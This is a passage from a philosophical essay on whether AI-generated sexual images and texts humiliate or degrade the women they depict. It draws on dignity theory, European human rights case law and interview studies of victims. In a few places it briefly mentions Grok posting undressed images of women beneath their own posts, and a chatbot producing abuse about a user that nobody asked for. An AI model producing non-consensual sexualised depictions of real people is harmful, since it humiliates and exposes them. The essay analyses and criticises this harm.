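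Rini and Cohen compare this with the self-criticism that the Chinese Communist Party extracted from its members under Mao, and insist that the harm does not reduce to distress or loss of reputation. The comparison is rather strong for the colleague, since nobody orders her to speak and she could keep quiet, though she would lose something by it. Any absurd rumour can also do this harm, with or without a picture. So illocutionary harm shows that labelled images injure people, but not that the image itself violates her. The case for that rests on De Ruiter's argument and the fact that an insult doesn't need to deceive anyone, which together seem sufficient. A sceptic who still defends the labelled image would also have to defend the man with the photograph in the office.

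### The image nobody sees

The three accounts give much weaker grounds for objecting to a hidden image. Story and Jenkins doubt that a private file is wrong in itself, because tampering implies an intention to alter someone's social identity, and a man who means to keep the file to himself has no such intention. They add that a file with no risk of being shared hardly ever exists, since the apps that make the images tend to include a share button. That risk is a good reason to object to most real files, but the objection no longer applies if we stipulate that the risk is zero.

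De Ruiter holds that a pornographic deepfake would wrong the woman it shows even if nobody but she saw it. She does not discuss the case in which the woman never sees it either. Her definition of the wrong, portraying someone as she would be unwilling to be portrayed, covers that case, but her explanation of the wrong does not. She explains it as interference with the process by which a person's identity takes shape among other people and in her own eyes, and that process requires somebody to see the image. In one passage de Ruiter allows that our objection may only be to how we appear "in footage shared with others". The women whose testimony supports her account had all seen the videos.

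Virtual domination looks more promising, because the man does control the figure on the screen. But Rini and Cohen take their definition of objectification from Andrea Dworkin, who held that it happens "through social means" and leaves a person with no individuality available socially. A file that only one man knows about does not obviously have this effect. More basically, controlling the picture gives him power over her only if the picture can already stand in for her, which the sceptic denies.

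Öhman resolves the dilemma by judging the practice instead of the individual case. He uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's method of asking how much context a description leaves out. If we describe only one man, one woman and one sealed file, Öhman finds no morally relevant difference from a fantasy. If we describe a large-scale practice in which men make pornography of women who did not agree to it, he condemns it because it helps to reduce women to sexual objects. He compares it to a student fraternity in the American South that used to hire black students to pose as slaves at its annual ball. The actors were willing and well paid, but most people on campus still thought the event seriously disrespectful, given the history of slavery.

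This solution makes it hard to say that the man has wronged his colleague. Öhman compares single videos to grains in a heap of sand, and accepts that the phenomenon would be just as harmful if any one video were removed. So the colleague has only the same complaint about the hidden image as every other woman. It also seems to follow that the first man to make such an image did nothing wrong, because there was no practice for him to join. Öhman takes a similar view of a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen during the day and then destroys them. He thinks whether this is wrong depends on whether such drawing plays a part in the oppression of women, and as far as he knows it does not.

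Others maintain that the individual woman is wronged. Kirkpatrick argues this from her authority over her own image. Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, a paper on the simulated people of *Star Trek*, considers someone who builds an interactive simulation of a real person, uses it once, deletes it and is never found out. Young thinks this may still infringe the person's claim to decide whether others can make a responsive version of her, although the infringement is weak and other interests can easily outweigh it. The simulation differs from a daydream because it exists outside the user's head and answers him. This distinction applies well to a chatbot that imitates the colleague and talks about sex in her voice, but much less well to a still picture, which exists outside his head without answering him.

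### The man with dementia

A person may be wronged by something that neither harms them nor comes to their notice, which makes a hidden image harder to defend. The best reason to think so is Ralf Stoecker's washcloth case, from the volume by Kaufmann and colleagues. A young man working for a home nursing service in place of military service took revenge on his client, an old man with dementia, by using the wrong washcloth on him. The carer described this in a published account, and Stoecker was struck by his frankness and apparent lack of guilt.

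Stoecker argues that the carer's act was so bad because it was deeply humiliating. Its consequences give little ground for complaint, since the old man was apparently not injured and presumably never realised what was going on. He would never have consented, but Stoecker thinks it sounds forced to say that the wrong is merely a violation of his autonomy. If the carer had used a brand of soap the old man had always refused to have in the house, that would also have gone against his wishes, but it would have been trivial.

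Stoecker's positive account explains how this is possible. He ties dignity to self-respect and to keeping a minimally decent identity, which people cannot always manage on their own. Someone who is ill, confused or unconscious depends on others to save face for him. The old man depended on his carer in this way, and the carer used the opportunity to debase him. Under war-crimes law, too, a victim can count as degraded without having been aware of it.

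The colleague is neither ill nor confused, but she is in much the same position with regard to a file she doesn't know exists. She cannot object to it, explain it or ask for its deletion, so any respect she receives in the matter has to come from the man who made it. To that extent, the comparison supports those who condemn the hidden image.

The cloth touched the old man's actual face, however. If the carer had instead left him alone and wiped the dirty cloth over the framed photograph beside his bed, with nobody watching, most people would think this contemptible. Fewer would say that the carer had done the same thing to the old man, and some would say that he had shown a vile attitude without doing anything to the old man at all. Kirkpatrick similarly grants that intuitions about private deepfakes are less firm than intuitions about the rape of an unconscious victim who never finds out.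 The washcloth case therefore shows that a wrong does not require harm or awareness, but it does not settle whether treating a picture this way counts as treating the person this way when no one else sees it.

### Whether dignity is the right word

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept, because it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. On that view, Stoecker's appeal to dignity is unnecessary. Stoecker himself reports that many writers use the charge of violating dignity as a conversation stopper, calling something evil without explaining why. The washcloth case is a fair reply to Macklin if respect means respect for people's choices, since the old man's choices do not explain how bad the act was. If respect for persons also rules out treating them with contempt, she can account for the case, and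 the disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. The dispute matters little for judging images, because a moderator who dropped the word "dignity" would still need some way to say whether a picture humiliates a woman or uses her.

Marcus Düwell raises a more troublesome objection in the volume's critical chapter. He accepts that looking at violations may be a useful first step but denies that we can derive a concept of dignity from them. One reason is that agreement about clear cases does not settle contested ones. We may all agree about torture and still not know whether embryos have dignity. Another is the circularity that the volume's editors leave unresolved. Religious thinkers used to hold that people compromise their own dignity by behaving in ways their religion forbids, and we can leave such cases off the list of violations only because we already have a different theory of dignity.

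Both points apply to the hidden image. Agreement about the old man does not settle whether pictures count, and anyone who lists the hidden image as a violation has already decided that they do. Düwell also warns that a method built on individual cases will give more attention to injustice between people who meet face to face than to injustice in the structure of a society. If Öhman is right, the wrong of hidden images is structural, and a close study of one man and one file is the wrong way to look for it. The dispute about the hidden image therefore stays open. The four categories apply to it only for those who accept, with Kirkpatrick, that making the picture is already a way of treating the person it shows, but they apply to the published image and the labelled image without that assumption.

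In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled on a case about Omega, a company that ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn where players fired laser guns at sensors on each other's clothing. The city had banned the game because players pretended to kill people, and the German courts agreed that this was an affront to human dignity, which the German constitution protects. The European court ruled that the ban did not unlawfully restrict trade in services, and added that other member states did not have to share the German conception of dignity.

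In Omega, courts found an offence against dignity in a simulation that injured nobody and that every player had agreed to join. The German objection was to what the game expressed about human life in general. No player had a grievance, and the ban did not require one. A legislator could use the same reasoning against sexual imagery that nobody but its maker will see. But this would give the colleague no claim of her own, because the reasoning would apply equally if the woman in the picture were invented.

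## Humiliation

Humiliation always happens to somebody, who then has a complaint of her own, whereas no player in the Omega case had a grievance. In *The Decent Society* (1996), a book about how institutions treat people, Avishai Margalit defined humiliation as any treatment or situation that gives people "a sound reason" to think their self-respect injured. By self-respect he meant the honour people grant themselves simply for being human. He distinguished it from self-esteem, which needs confirmation from others.

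The definition leads to what Margalit himself called the paradox of humiliation. Nobody can stop a person from being human, so it is hard to see how anyone could injure a self-respect that rests only on being human. The philosopher James Laing's *The harm of humiliation* (2023) describes a way out, which is to rest self-respect on more than that. A woman also values herself as a teacher, a Christian or somebody's daughter, and as a person in control of her own body, and other people can attack all of these. This wider reading suits generated sexual imagery, because a nudified portrait interferes with how a woman appears as a colleague, a daughter or a believer, even though it doesn't make her any less human.

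### Being humiliated and feeling humiliated

By Margalit's test, a person is humiliated if they have a sound reason to feel so, whether or not they do, and they can also feel humiliated without such a reason. Generated images can provide examples of all four combinations of being and feeling humiliated, or not. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports Australian interviews with 15 people targeted with sexualised deepfakes and 10 who had made or shared them, and two of the combinations appear there. A woman given the name Kim was humiliated and felt it. The images went to people she knew, her mother began to get messages, and Kim was "incredibly embarrassed". A man given the name John said that he and his friends had not considered the woman's side because they did not assume the images would get back to her. If the images never reached her, she was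 humiliated in front of his friends without feeling it.

The examples of the other two combinations are invented. A minister may feel humiliated by a generated picture of himself drowning in paperwork, but the picture gives him no sound reason to think his self-respect has been injured. An employee who laughs at a picture of himself as a dancing elf is not humiliated and does not feel humiliated.

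Some philosophers start from the feeling of humiliation instead. Daniel Statman argues in *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* (2000) that explaining humiliation through human dignity makes it too "philosophical" and detaches it from psychological reality. He has a point, because under Margalit's definition a judge or moderator can tell a distressed woman that her reason for feeling humiliated is not a sound one. But if humiliation were only a feeling, a less sensitive woman would have a weaker complaint than a more sensitive one about the same picture, and the woman in John's images would have none. Laing also argues that pain cannot explain why humiliation is bad for people. A man who wrongly believes that people are laughing at him is in pain, but he has not suffered the same harm as a man who happily joins in the laughter without realising that it is aimed at him.

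### Humiliation and insult

Margalit distinguishes insult, which lowers someone's social position, from humiliation, which injures their self-respect. He lists three ways of humiliating people: treating them as if they were beasts, machines or subhumans; acting in ways that show or cause their loss of basic control; and rejecting them from the "family of Man". Showing a woman as an animal or a thing falls under the first, so humiliation overlaps with dehumanisation. *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* (2012) questions whether a single concept can cover every kind of maltreatment that makes a society's institutions less than decent.

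Most generated sexual imagery fits the loss of control best. The philosopher Christian Neuhäuser, in the volume by Kaufmann and colleagues, gives the example of German law, which did not recognise rape within marriage until 1997. He argues that a society that denies women control over their own sexual activity does not treat them as agents with self-respect. A fabricated scene shows a woman in sex she did not choose, and she cannot prevent the scene from being made, though it takes no control of her body. Few people would consider a say in whom they appear to have sex with a luxury. This makes it much harder to object that such control isn't basic because everyone has to put up with unflattering photographs and cartoons.

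Rejection usually comes from the people who see the image. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* describes a 23-year-old student, well known for her outspoken role in several voluntary organisations, whose peers circulated explicit images with her face in them. She was pressured to resign from every organisation, and her mother told her to give up her studies and leave campus. The people who made the images could not have done all this without others' cooperation.

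The line between insult and humiliation is hard to draw in such cases. Someone put sexual deepfakes of Taylor, another of the Australian interviewees, on a fake page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. One of her managers followed the page and thought it was her second job. If all she lost was some respectability at work, Margalit would have to call that an insult. Neuhäuser thinks this distinction is too sharp and puts "social dignity" between honour and human dignity. In his example, a school suspends a respected teacher for belonging to the wrong religion. Nobody denies that the teacher is human, and teaching isn't essential to a good life, but he is still humiliated because of how people now see him in public.

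If Neuhäuser is right, what counts as humiliating depends partly on the society. Having no shoes is debasing in some places and unremarkable in others. Editing a headscarf out of a photo may humiliate one woman and be trivial to another, even if both pictures look equally harmless to a moderator in a third country. Anyone applying this category therefore has to know something about the life of the person depicted.

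### Displaying power

Margalit's definition concerns the reason humiliation gives a person more than how one person humiliates another. Hannes Kuch, in the chapter after Neuhäuser's, argues that humiliation is always a communicative act. He starts from Hegel's idea that people can relate to themselves only through recognition by others, which leaves them open to injury by anyone who conspicuously withholds it. Words alone can injure a person this way, as when someone mimics their stammer. A slap in the face also injures them this way, however light it is.

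Torture is Kuch's hardest case, because it seems to be about pain. He argues that torturers are mostly not after information, since a victim will eventually say anything. In his view, the violence becomes an end in itself, a way to demonstrate the torturer's absolute power and expose the victim's powerlessness. Kuch gives great weight to the photographs from Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. The soldiers smiled at the camera even though the pictures could become evidence against them. He infers that the camera was part of the humiliation because it brought in an audience.

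A sexual deepfake can be a demonstration of this kind. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) use the same Australian interviews to study motives. After a woman they call Zara turned down a friend's romantic interest, he threatened to make naked pictures of her and send them round. She described the feeling behind the threat as "I can do this, and there's nothing you can do about it".

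The comparison with Abu Ghraib holds only in part. The prisoners were helpless, and the photographs recorded it. The woman in a deepfake never undressed or knelt, so the helplessness in the picture is invented. But she cannot stop people from making the picture and passing it on, and publishing it shows this whether or not anyone believes the scene. Mahr describes how opponents of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub circulated a fabricated pornographic video of her in 2018. Few people believed it was real, but it still set off a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats.

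The person depicted does not have to believe the message to be humiliated by it, either. Laing quotes Big Eagle, a Santee Sioux chief, who recalled that many white settlers behaved as though they were better than the Indians. The Dakotas did not accept this, but it is still reasonable to say that the settlers humiliated them.

### Whether humiliation needs an audience

Laing holds that to undergo humiliation is to appear to another person in a humiliating way. Someone who falls in an empty street has not undergone humiliation, but someone who falls in front of a crowd may have. This account fits public reply threads well. When Grok posts an undressed image of a woman beneath her own post, she and her followers each know that the others can see it. Users who repeat the request or add a joke then join in the humiliation. Laing uses a scene from Proust in which an actress plants friends in a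 theatre to laugh at a nervous young singer. Several other actresses who knew nothing of the plan start laughing too, until the stage manager brings down the curtain.

Laing adds that the target's response can sometimes defeat an attempt to humiliate. The singer might have won the audience over by singing superbly. A woman in a reply thread can also answer, and a good answer may turn the mockery back on the person who began it, but any answer draws attention to the picture.

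If Kuch is right that humiliation communicates disrespect, it is hard to see how a private file humiliates the woman it shows before anybody finds it, since neither she nor any witness has seen it. One could reply that the maker is the audience, since Laing requires only that she appear in a humiliating light to another person. But she can also appear that way to him in a daydream, so the reply would make every contemptuous fantasy a humiliation, which few people would accept.

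The private file may wrong the woman in some other way, but humiliation is a poor name for the wrong until she learns of the file or somebody besides the maker sees it. There are still reasons to count it as humiliation. Ralf Stoecker called the washcloth incident deeply humiliating although only the carer knew what he had done, and Margalit's definition does not mention an audience. If the woman found the file on the man's laptop, she would have a sound reason to think her self-respect injured, and it seems odd that this reason would not exist until she opened the folder. Margalit's own example is Uncle Tom, the contented slave, who is humiliated without knowing it. But the difference between the two cases seems decisive, because Tom's enslavement affects how everybody treats him, whereas the hidden file does not change how anyone treats the woman.

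The audience can be small, and having one's daughter see the images may well be worse than having ten thousand strangers see them. One man in the Australian study shared fakes of a former partner in WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace, and in another group that included her adult daughter.

Laing also distinguishes the event of humiliation from a humiliating state, such as having to live in a cramped and unsanitary home, which plausibly consists in being liable to such events. The risk that a hidden file could leak does not seem enough to put the woman in this state, because anyone with a photograph online is liable to nudification, and nearly everyone would then be in the same state. A threat differs because it picks out a particular person. Once Zara's friend had told her what he could do, she lived with the possibility whether or not he ever made a picture.

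### Whether the maker has to mean it

Neuhäuser holds that it is normally possible to humiliate someone without intending to, and Margalit's definition covers conditions as well as acts. This matters for the Australian interviews, in which perpetrators described different motives. Stella, another of the women interviewed, said her former partner's images were "definitely designed to humiliate me with my family". Two of the men admitted wanting revenge on a former partner, and one of them said he had been fully aware of the harm he might cause. Other perpetrators mentioned curiosity, the ease of using the tools, and their friends' approval. One said his friends were "in awe" of the picture and that he took pride in it as a piece of work.

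These ten people were explaining their own conduct, and some had an obvious interest in sounding thoughtless rather than cruel. But even if they told the truth, the woman whose picture impressed the maker's friends has as much reason to think her self-respect injured as if he had hated her, since in both cases a group of men looked at a naked picture of her for fun. That he barely thought of her is no excuse, and she might find it more humiliating than hatred. An offence that requires proof of intent to humiliate will therefore miss some people who did humiliate someone.

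Intention still affects how bad the act is, and sometimes what kind of act it is. One man made fakes of his friends in sexual acts with other men for their stag parties, and described this as "a bit of a stitch up". Such a picture may be only teasing between close friends who do this to each other, but not when someone sends it to a man's employer to ruin him.

### Whether images of one woman humiliate women

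Stag-party fakes of this kind are funny only to people who think being gay is something to laugh at, so a gay man in the chat might reasonably feel that the joke was also about him. Neuhäuser argues that a whole group can be humiliated, although only individuals have dignity, and he describes three ways this happens. Sexual images of one woman politician are a good test of all three.

Direct group humiliation happens when every member of a group faces the same treatment because of their membership. Neuhäuser imagines an airport that sends everyone who looks Muslim to a special, more thorough security check. Fakes of one politician do not treat other women this way, because they do not show them. The tools for making fakes come closer to direct group humiliation. DeepNude, for example, worked only on women, so anyone could use it against any woman. Most women would never have appeared in its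 output, but Neuhäuser argues that the airport check also potentially humiliates Muslims who have never flown, because they might want to fly at any time.

Symbolic group humiliation is the defilement of something that stands for the group, such as a Jewish graveyard. Neuhäuser does require intention here, along with a connection to a real threat. He therefore excludes burning American flags, which may insult people but does not signal any danger that they will be excluded from humankind. A woman politician does not stand for all women merely by holding office. The first woman to lead a country might, and if the maker of generated sexual images of her posted them with threats against other women who run for election, both conditions would be met. Without something of that kind, calling such images symbolic humiliation is an exaggeration.

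In representative group humiliation, mistreating one member of a group humiliates the rest. Neuhäuser argues that this happens only if the act targets a part of identity that the members share and that matters to their self-respect, and if society approves of the act or fails to take appropriate measures. He uses this to explain why even a happily married woman had reason to feel humiliated while German law did not recognise marital rape. He also points out that the Los Angeles riots of 1992 began when a jury acquitted the white policemen who had beaten Rodney King, not when people learned of the beating.

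Sexual images of a woman politician often meet the conditions about identity. Mahr reports that many people see the fakes of Kamala Harris and Giorgia Meloni as attempts to discredit women in public life by presenting them as sexually impure and unfit for authority. Such images attack a politician through her sex. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues cite estimates that women make up about 99% of the people in pornographic deepfake videos, which makes it hard to believe that the choice of target is accidental. The case is less clear when an admirer makes such a picture for his own arousal, although Neuhäuser does not require him to intend anything against women.

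On Neuhäuser's account, whether the images humiliate other women depends on the response. Other women are humiliated if nobody with authority acts, but if the platform removes the images and the police investigate, they may only be insulted on the politician's behalf. After Grok's sexualised images spread in early 2026, officials in France and India announced investigations. Whether that was enough is a matter of judgment, and Neuhäuser does not say how to decide what counts as an appropriate response. Since nobody can tell from an image alone whether it humiliates women as a group, his account is more useful for judging governments and platforms than for judging pictures.

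### Generated text

None of these interviews concerned abuse written by a language model, so the examples here are invented. If a man asks a chatbot for a rhyme about a colleague's missed deadlines and reads it out at lunch, he has insulted her, perhaps affectionately. If he instead asks for a scene in which she begs her colleagues, by name, for sex, and emails it to all of them, she has a sound reason to think her self-respect injured, even though nobody will believe the scene happened. It shows her without control over herself in front of people she has to work with, and none of them can pretend not to have read it.

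Humiliation applies to text more easily than Benn's consent argument does, because it requires only that readers know who the scene is about. A name is enough for that, without a likeness or any trace of a photograph. Kuch writes that a proper name gives people their place among others, which is why those who want to humiliate them have often targeted it.

A man who has a model write the abuse is still the one who humiliates, because he chose the subject and the readers, as he would have if he had hired a ghostwriter. It is harder to say whether a user is humiliated when a chatbot produces abuse about them that nobody requested. On Kuch's account, the words must express an actor's disrespect, and it is doubtful that there is such an actor here. Laing allows that some humiliations have no humiliator, as when a person falls over in public, but he still thinks somebody has to be watching, which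 is not the case when a user is alone with the chatbot.

### What people targeted by image-based abuse report

The largest interview study of image-based sexual abuse (making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone without their consent) mostly predates generated imagery. McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 people for *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’* (2020), 25 each in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, between November 2017 and July 2018. They recruited mainly through social media, victim-support groups and word of mouth. Sixty-seven participants were women and 51 were under 30. Very few had been the subject of digitally altered images.

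McGlynn and colleagues grouped the harms under five themes: social rupture, constancy, existential threat, isolation and constrained liberty. Social rupture is a break so severe that people divided their lives into before and after the abuse. Constancy means that the images stay available, so each new viewing repeats the abuse. Many women said they felt "degraded", "mortified", "ashamed" or "stupid", and several thought the worst thing that had happened, or could happen, was their families finding out. One participant, a woman of colour, described racist and misogynistic comments about her.

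Two findings are relevant to the definition of humiliation. Participants described much the same harms whether their abuser was a partner, a friend or a stranger, although respondents to the surveys by Henry, Beard and Given judged images of a partner more harshly than images of a celebrity. Much of the suffering also came from an audience that participants could not see, and some analysed every conversation for signs that the other person had seen the pictures. This supports Laing's view that humiliation concerns how one appears to other people, and that it can spoil a relationship even when nobody mentions it.

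The later Australian interviews are a better guide to fabricated images, though the sample is much smaller. A recruitment company found the participants in its database, and the researchers interviewed them over Zoom in June 2024. Many of the harms matched those in the earlier study, but Flynn, Eaton and colleagues identify the burden of proving that an image is fake as distinctive. Stella's former partner had sent her the images, insisted that they showed her, and told her that nobody else would know. She did not want to explain herself to a male police officer and did not know how anyone could establish that the woman in the picture was not her. Proving the image false can then humiliate her again, because she has to show it to strangers and discuss it with them.

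Both studies recruited people who knew what had happened to them and considered it abuse. They are strong evidence about what humiliation feels like, but they cannot show how often people are humiliated without knowing it, or how many are untroubled by such images. McGlynn and colleagues treat making or sharing the images as wrong whatever the consequences, partly so that nobody expects a victim to react in a particular way.

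### Where humiliation and consent disagree

Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, argues that dignity protects people specifically against humiliation and degradation. In one of his cases, a robber panics during a struggle and shoots a man in the chest. In a variation, the attacker makes the man kneel and shoots him from behind. Both killings are equally against the man's wishes, so respect for his choices cannot explain why the second strikes most people as a far greater affront to human dignity.

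A woman might refuse two fakes equally. One shows her in a bikini on a beach. The other shows her kneeling naked in front of her colleagues, and the maker posts it in the colleagues' group chat. Both fail the consent test, but Margalit and Kuch can explain why the second is worse. It displays her powerlessness to people whose respect she needs every day.

A person can also be humiliated by something they consented to. Kuch argues that people need recognition so badly that they will sometimes accept humiliation to get any. A new member of a group of friends might agree to let them make a sexual fake of him because the alternative is to be left out. Even if nobody forced him, he has a sound reason to think that his friends hold him in contempt. Caution is needed here, because some people enjoy a humiliating role in sex, and an outsider who overrules them does not obviously respect them more.

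In other cases consent is the better test. Suppose a fan generates a glamorous nude of a singer without her consent and posts it, and everyone who sees it admires her. Most people would say he wronged her. It is much less clear that he humiliated her, since nobody is mocking her and few would think less of her. Anyone who claims he did has to give a sound reason for her to consider her self-respect injured, and the most likely reason is that he did not ask her.

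## Degradation

A fake nude that flatters a singer may not humiliate her, but it could still degrade her. In the dictionary sense, to degrade people is to lower their rank, as an army does when it demotes an officer. That sense seems to clash with human dignity, which everyone is supposed to have equally. European judges have had to deal with this clash since the 1970s because they decide case by case whether treatment is degrading or only unpleasant.

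### The European test

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment", and allows no exceptions. In the volume by Kaufmann and colleagues, the human rights lawyer Elaine Webster uses the case law on this article to work out what degradation is. She thinks we can learn something about the moral concept from judges who have applied the word to many real complaints, though she doesn't claim that it has to match the legal one.

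The main test for degrading treatment comes from *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), a case about interrogation techniques that British security forces used in Northern Ireland in the early 1970s. The European Court of Human Rights called the techniques degrading because they aroused "feelings of fear, anguish and inferiority capable of humiliating and debasing" the detainees, and might break their resistance. The Court also considers whether treatment drives people to act against their will or conscience, or shows contempt for their personality.

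The treatment must also reach a minimum level of severity. Whether it does depends on how long it lasted, how it affected the person, and sometimes the person's sex, age and health. In 1994 the Court accepted that a Spanish family living close to a waste-treatment plant had endured very difficult conditions, but it did not find the conditions degrading. It has found degradation in overcrowded cells full of insects, in the corporal punishment of a boy, and in a search in which guards made a prisoner strip in front of a woman and touched his genitals and his food with bare hands.

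In the boy's case, *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), the Court said it may be enough that people are humiliated in their own eyes. Webster reads this to mean only that nobody else has to witness the treatment, not that the person's feelings decide the matter, since the Court later repeated the principle in a case where it found no humiliation. The judges decide for themselves whether the person had what Margalit calls a sound reason to feel humiliated. Treatment can also be degrading without anyone intending it. In a 2004 Latvian case, the Court found degrading treatment although the applicant accepted that nobody had meant to humiliate him.

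The test about acting against one's will could easily make every unwanted image degrading. Webster argues for a narrower reading. She quotes the European Commission of Human Rights, the Court's former sister body, which said that detainees subjected to the Northern Irish techniques could not decide to resist or give in "with any degree of independence". On this reading, an act degrades people if it attacks their capacity to decide, and overriding a decision is not enough. Someone who nudifies a colleague's portrait ignores her wishes but leaves that capacity intact. If he threatens to publish the picture unless she withdraws a complaint against him, he comes much closer to degrading her in this sense, even if he never shares it.

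### Rank without reputation

A group of East African Asians complained to the Commission about their treatment by the United Kingdom. They proposed the dictionary definition, under which treatment degrades people if it lowers them in "rank, position, reputation or character". In its 1973 report, the Commission thought this a useful starting point but too broad, because Article 3 was meant to prevent particularly serious interferences with human dignity. In a 1997 Finnish case, the Court did not use the dictionary wording but asked whether the treatment had adversely affected the applicant's personality.

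Webster explains why degradation does not depend on reputation or social position. These vary from person to person, whereas everyone is equal in dignity under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If degradation meant a loss of standing, it would be easier to degrade a bank director than a vagrant, and hardly possible to degrade a convicted prisoner.

Webster keeps the idea of rank, though, and takes her version of it from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Dignity once meant the high rank of a few. Waldron argues, drawing on Gregory Vlastos, that modern societies have kept this rank and extended to everyone the privileges that used to belong to nobles. In 1785, for example, Catherine the Great exempted Russian nobles from corporal punishment, while landowners could still have their serfs flogged. The *Tyrer* ruling gives a similar protection to any boy. To degrade people is therefore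 to lower them from a rank that everyone shares, which Webster calls an "abuse of equal high rank".

On this account, much of what people lose through generated images is not degradation. When one of Taylor's managers mistook the fake OnlyFans page for her second job, Taylor lost some standing at work, which is different from equal rank. A forged video of a minister taking a bribe may end his career without placing him beneath anyone. If rank is equal, a fake can also degrade a woman who already makes pornography just as much as it can degrade a judge. This answers the common excuse that a fake takes little from her because she has no reputation for modesty to lose.

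It is not obvious, however, why a sexual image lowers anyone's rank. If it does so because it shows a woman naked or having sex, then women who really do appear naked must rank lower than other people. That prejudice makes these images such effective weapons, and calling them degrading for that reason would repeat it. A case about a prisoner's hair suggests a way to avoid this.

### The shaved head

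In *Yankov v. Bulgaria* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint from Todor Yankov, a company director with a doctorate in economics who was in prison during his trial. On 10 March 1998, prison staff searched him before a meeting with his lawyers and found a typescript about his detention, in which he called the warders "well-fed idlers". The governor ordered seven days in an isolation cell for offensive statements. Before Yankov went there, the prison administration had his head shaved, with no other prisoners watching. Nine days later he appeared at a public hearing, where people could still see that his head had been shaved.

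The Bulgarian government called the shaving a hygienic measure against parasites. The Court rejected this because nobody had reported an infestation and it was unclear why the isolation cell needed stricter hygiene than the others. It held that forced shaving changes people's appearance against their will, which is very likely to make them feel inferior, and that staff, visitors and the public can see the change at once. Because the prison had shaved Yankov while punishing him for criticising the warders, he also had reason to believe that it meant to humiliate him. Taking into account his age, 55, and the public hearing, the Court found the treatment degrading.

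The prison degraded Yankov by shaving his head as though he had no say in his appearance, apparently to punish him for what he had written. A shaved head is not degrading in itself, and many men choose one. Similarly, a nudified picture can degrade a woman even if nakedness is nothing to be ashamed of, because someone else has decided that the public will see her naked. The parallel is closest when the maker wants to put her in her place, as seems likely with the fabricated video that opponents of the journalist Rana Ayyub circulated.

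The visible mark applies less neatly to generated images. Hair grows back, while copies of an image can circulate for years. But everyone who met Yankov could see his shaved head, whereas people who have not seen a fake notice nothing when they meet the woman it shows. An altered photograph beneath her own post on X is more like the shaved head, because anyone who looks her up will find it. Yankov could at least tell who had seen the mark, unlike the women who searched every conversation for signs that the other person had seen their pictures.

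The biggest difference is that Yankov was in the power of the people who shaved him. He could not leave or refuse, and they were responsible for his welfare. A classmate with a nudifier app has no such power over a girl and does nothing to her body. Webster's *Interpretation of the Prohibition of Torture* (2016) surveys the situations in which the Court has found a violation of Article 3, and none involves a picture of something that did not happen. The closest are cases in which the authorities displayed people in handcuffs or in a cage, sometimes in front of their families, and attacks on Jehovah's Witnesses in Georgia, where recording and broadcasting the violence made it worse. There, exposure added to the degradation of people who had already been handcuffed, caged or beaten. Extending the idea to a fabricated scene, where there is only the exposure, seems reasonable but goes beyond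 these cases.

The Yankov judgment also gives some support to sceptics about the harm of hidden images. Yankov had apparently shown his typescript to nobody before the prison seized it, and the European Court of Human Rights treated this as one reason that punishing him violated his freedom of expression. His insults were much milder than a sexual fake, but the judges evidently thought that abuse nobody has read harms its targets less.

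### One slap

In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), the Court relaxed the severity requirement for unnecessary force by police. Two young men, one of them 17, said that officers at a Brussels police station had slapped each of them once in the face. In 2013 a chamber of the Court had decided that, even if this was true, a single slap by an exasperated officer, with no lasting effect, was not severe enough to violate Article 3. The Grand Chamber, which rehears the most important cases, disagreed by 14 votes to 3. It held that police officers diminish a person's dignity and violate Article 3 whenever they use force that the person's own conduct has not made strictly necessary, however small the effect. It added that a slap strikes the part of a person's body that "expresses his individuality, manifests his social identity", and that the officer's thoughtlessness was irrelevant.

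The three dissenting judges in *Bouyid v Belgium* thought findings like the majority's trivialised Article 3. Mavronicola (2019) defends the majority, arguing that seemingly banal, everyday violence can still breach an absolute right.

Some of the majority's reasoning applies well to generated images. Its remarks about the face support de Ruiter's claim that a face is central to who someone is. Its refusal to excuse thoughtlessness applies to the makers in the Australian interviews who blamed curiosity or easy-to-use tools. But the majority relied on the power that police officers have over people they are supposed to protect. Makers of images usually lack that power, so the older rule, which requires a minimum level of severity, is the better guide for judging them.

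The dissenters' worry is also more pressing for images. If running a friend's photograph through a comic ageing filter counts as degradation, then calling a fabricated rape degrading adds little to our description of it. A severity test measures gravity, which the consent test did not. Judges of an image could ask how long it stayed online, how it affected the person shown, and whether she was 14 or 40. They would still disagree about borderline cases, as the two rulings on the same slaps show.

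### People who don't know, and the dead

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes "outrages upon personal dignity" a war crime. A separate list of elements sets out what a prosecutor must prove, and British law reproduces it in *The International Criminal Court Act 2001 (Elements of Crimes) Regulations 2001* (2001). In a war between states, the perpetrator must have humiliated, degraded or otherwise violated the dignity of one or more persons, so severely that people would generally recognise it as an outrage. The act must be connected to the war, and the perpetrator must have known the facts that made it a war. According to a footnote, "persons" can include the dead, the victim "need not personally be aware" of the violation, and the victim's cultural background matters.

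Few generated images could be war crimes, because a war crime requires an armed conflict. The victims must also be in the hands of the perpetrator's side, according to an International Criminal Court decision quoted by the Case Matrix Network. The elements of the crime are still useful here because courts have applied them to photographs of people who could not know about the photographs.

In 2016 a court in Frankfurt convicted a jihadist who had posted pictures on Facebook of himself with the severed heads of two Syrian soldiers. The court held that his crime was posing with the heads, which turned the dead men into trophies, and not recording or posting the pictures. The same year a Finnish court convicted an Iraqi sergeant over a similar picture, chiefly because he had made it visible to a very large number of people. In 2019 a court in The Hague convicted a man both for posing beside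 a corpse on a cross and for publishing the photograph. It acquitted him over another degrading picture, which he had sent privately to one person, because it found that sending the picture had continued the humiliation but was not serious enough to be a war crime.

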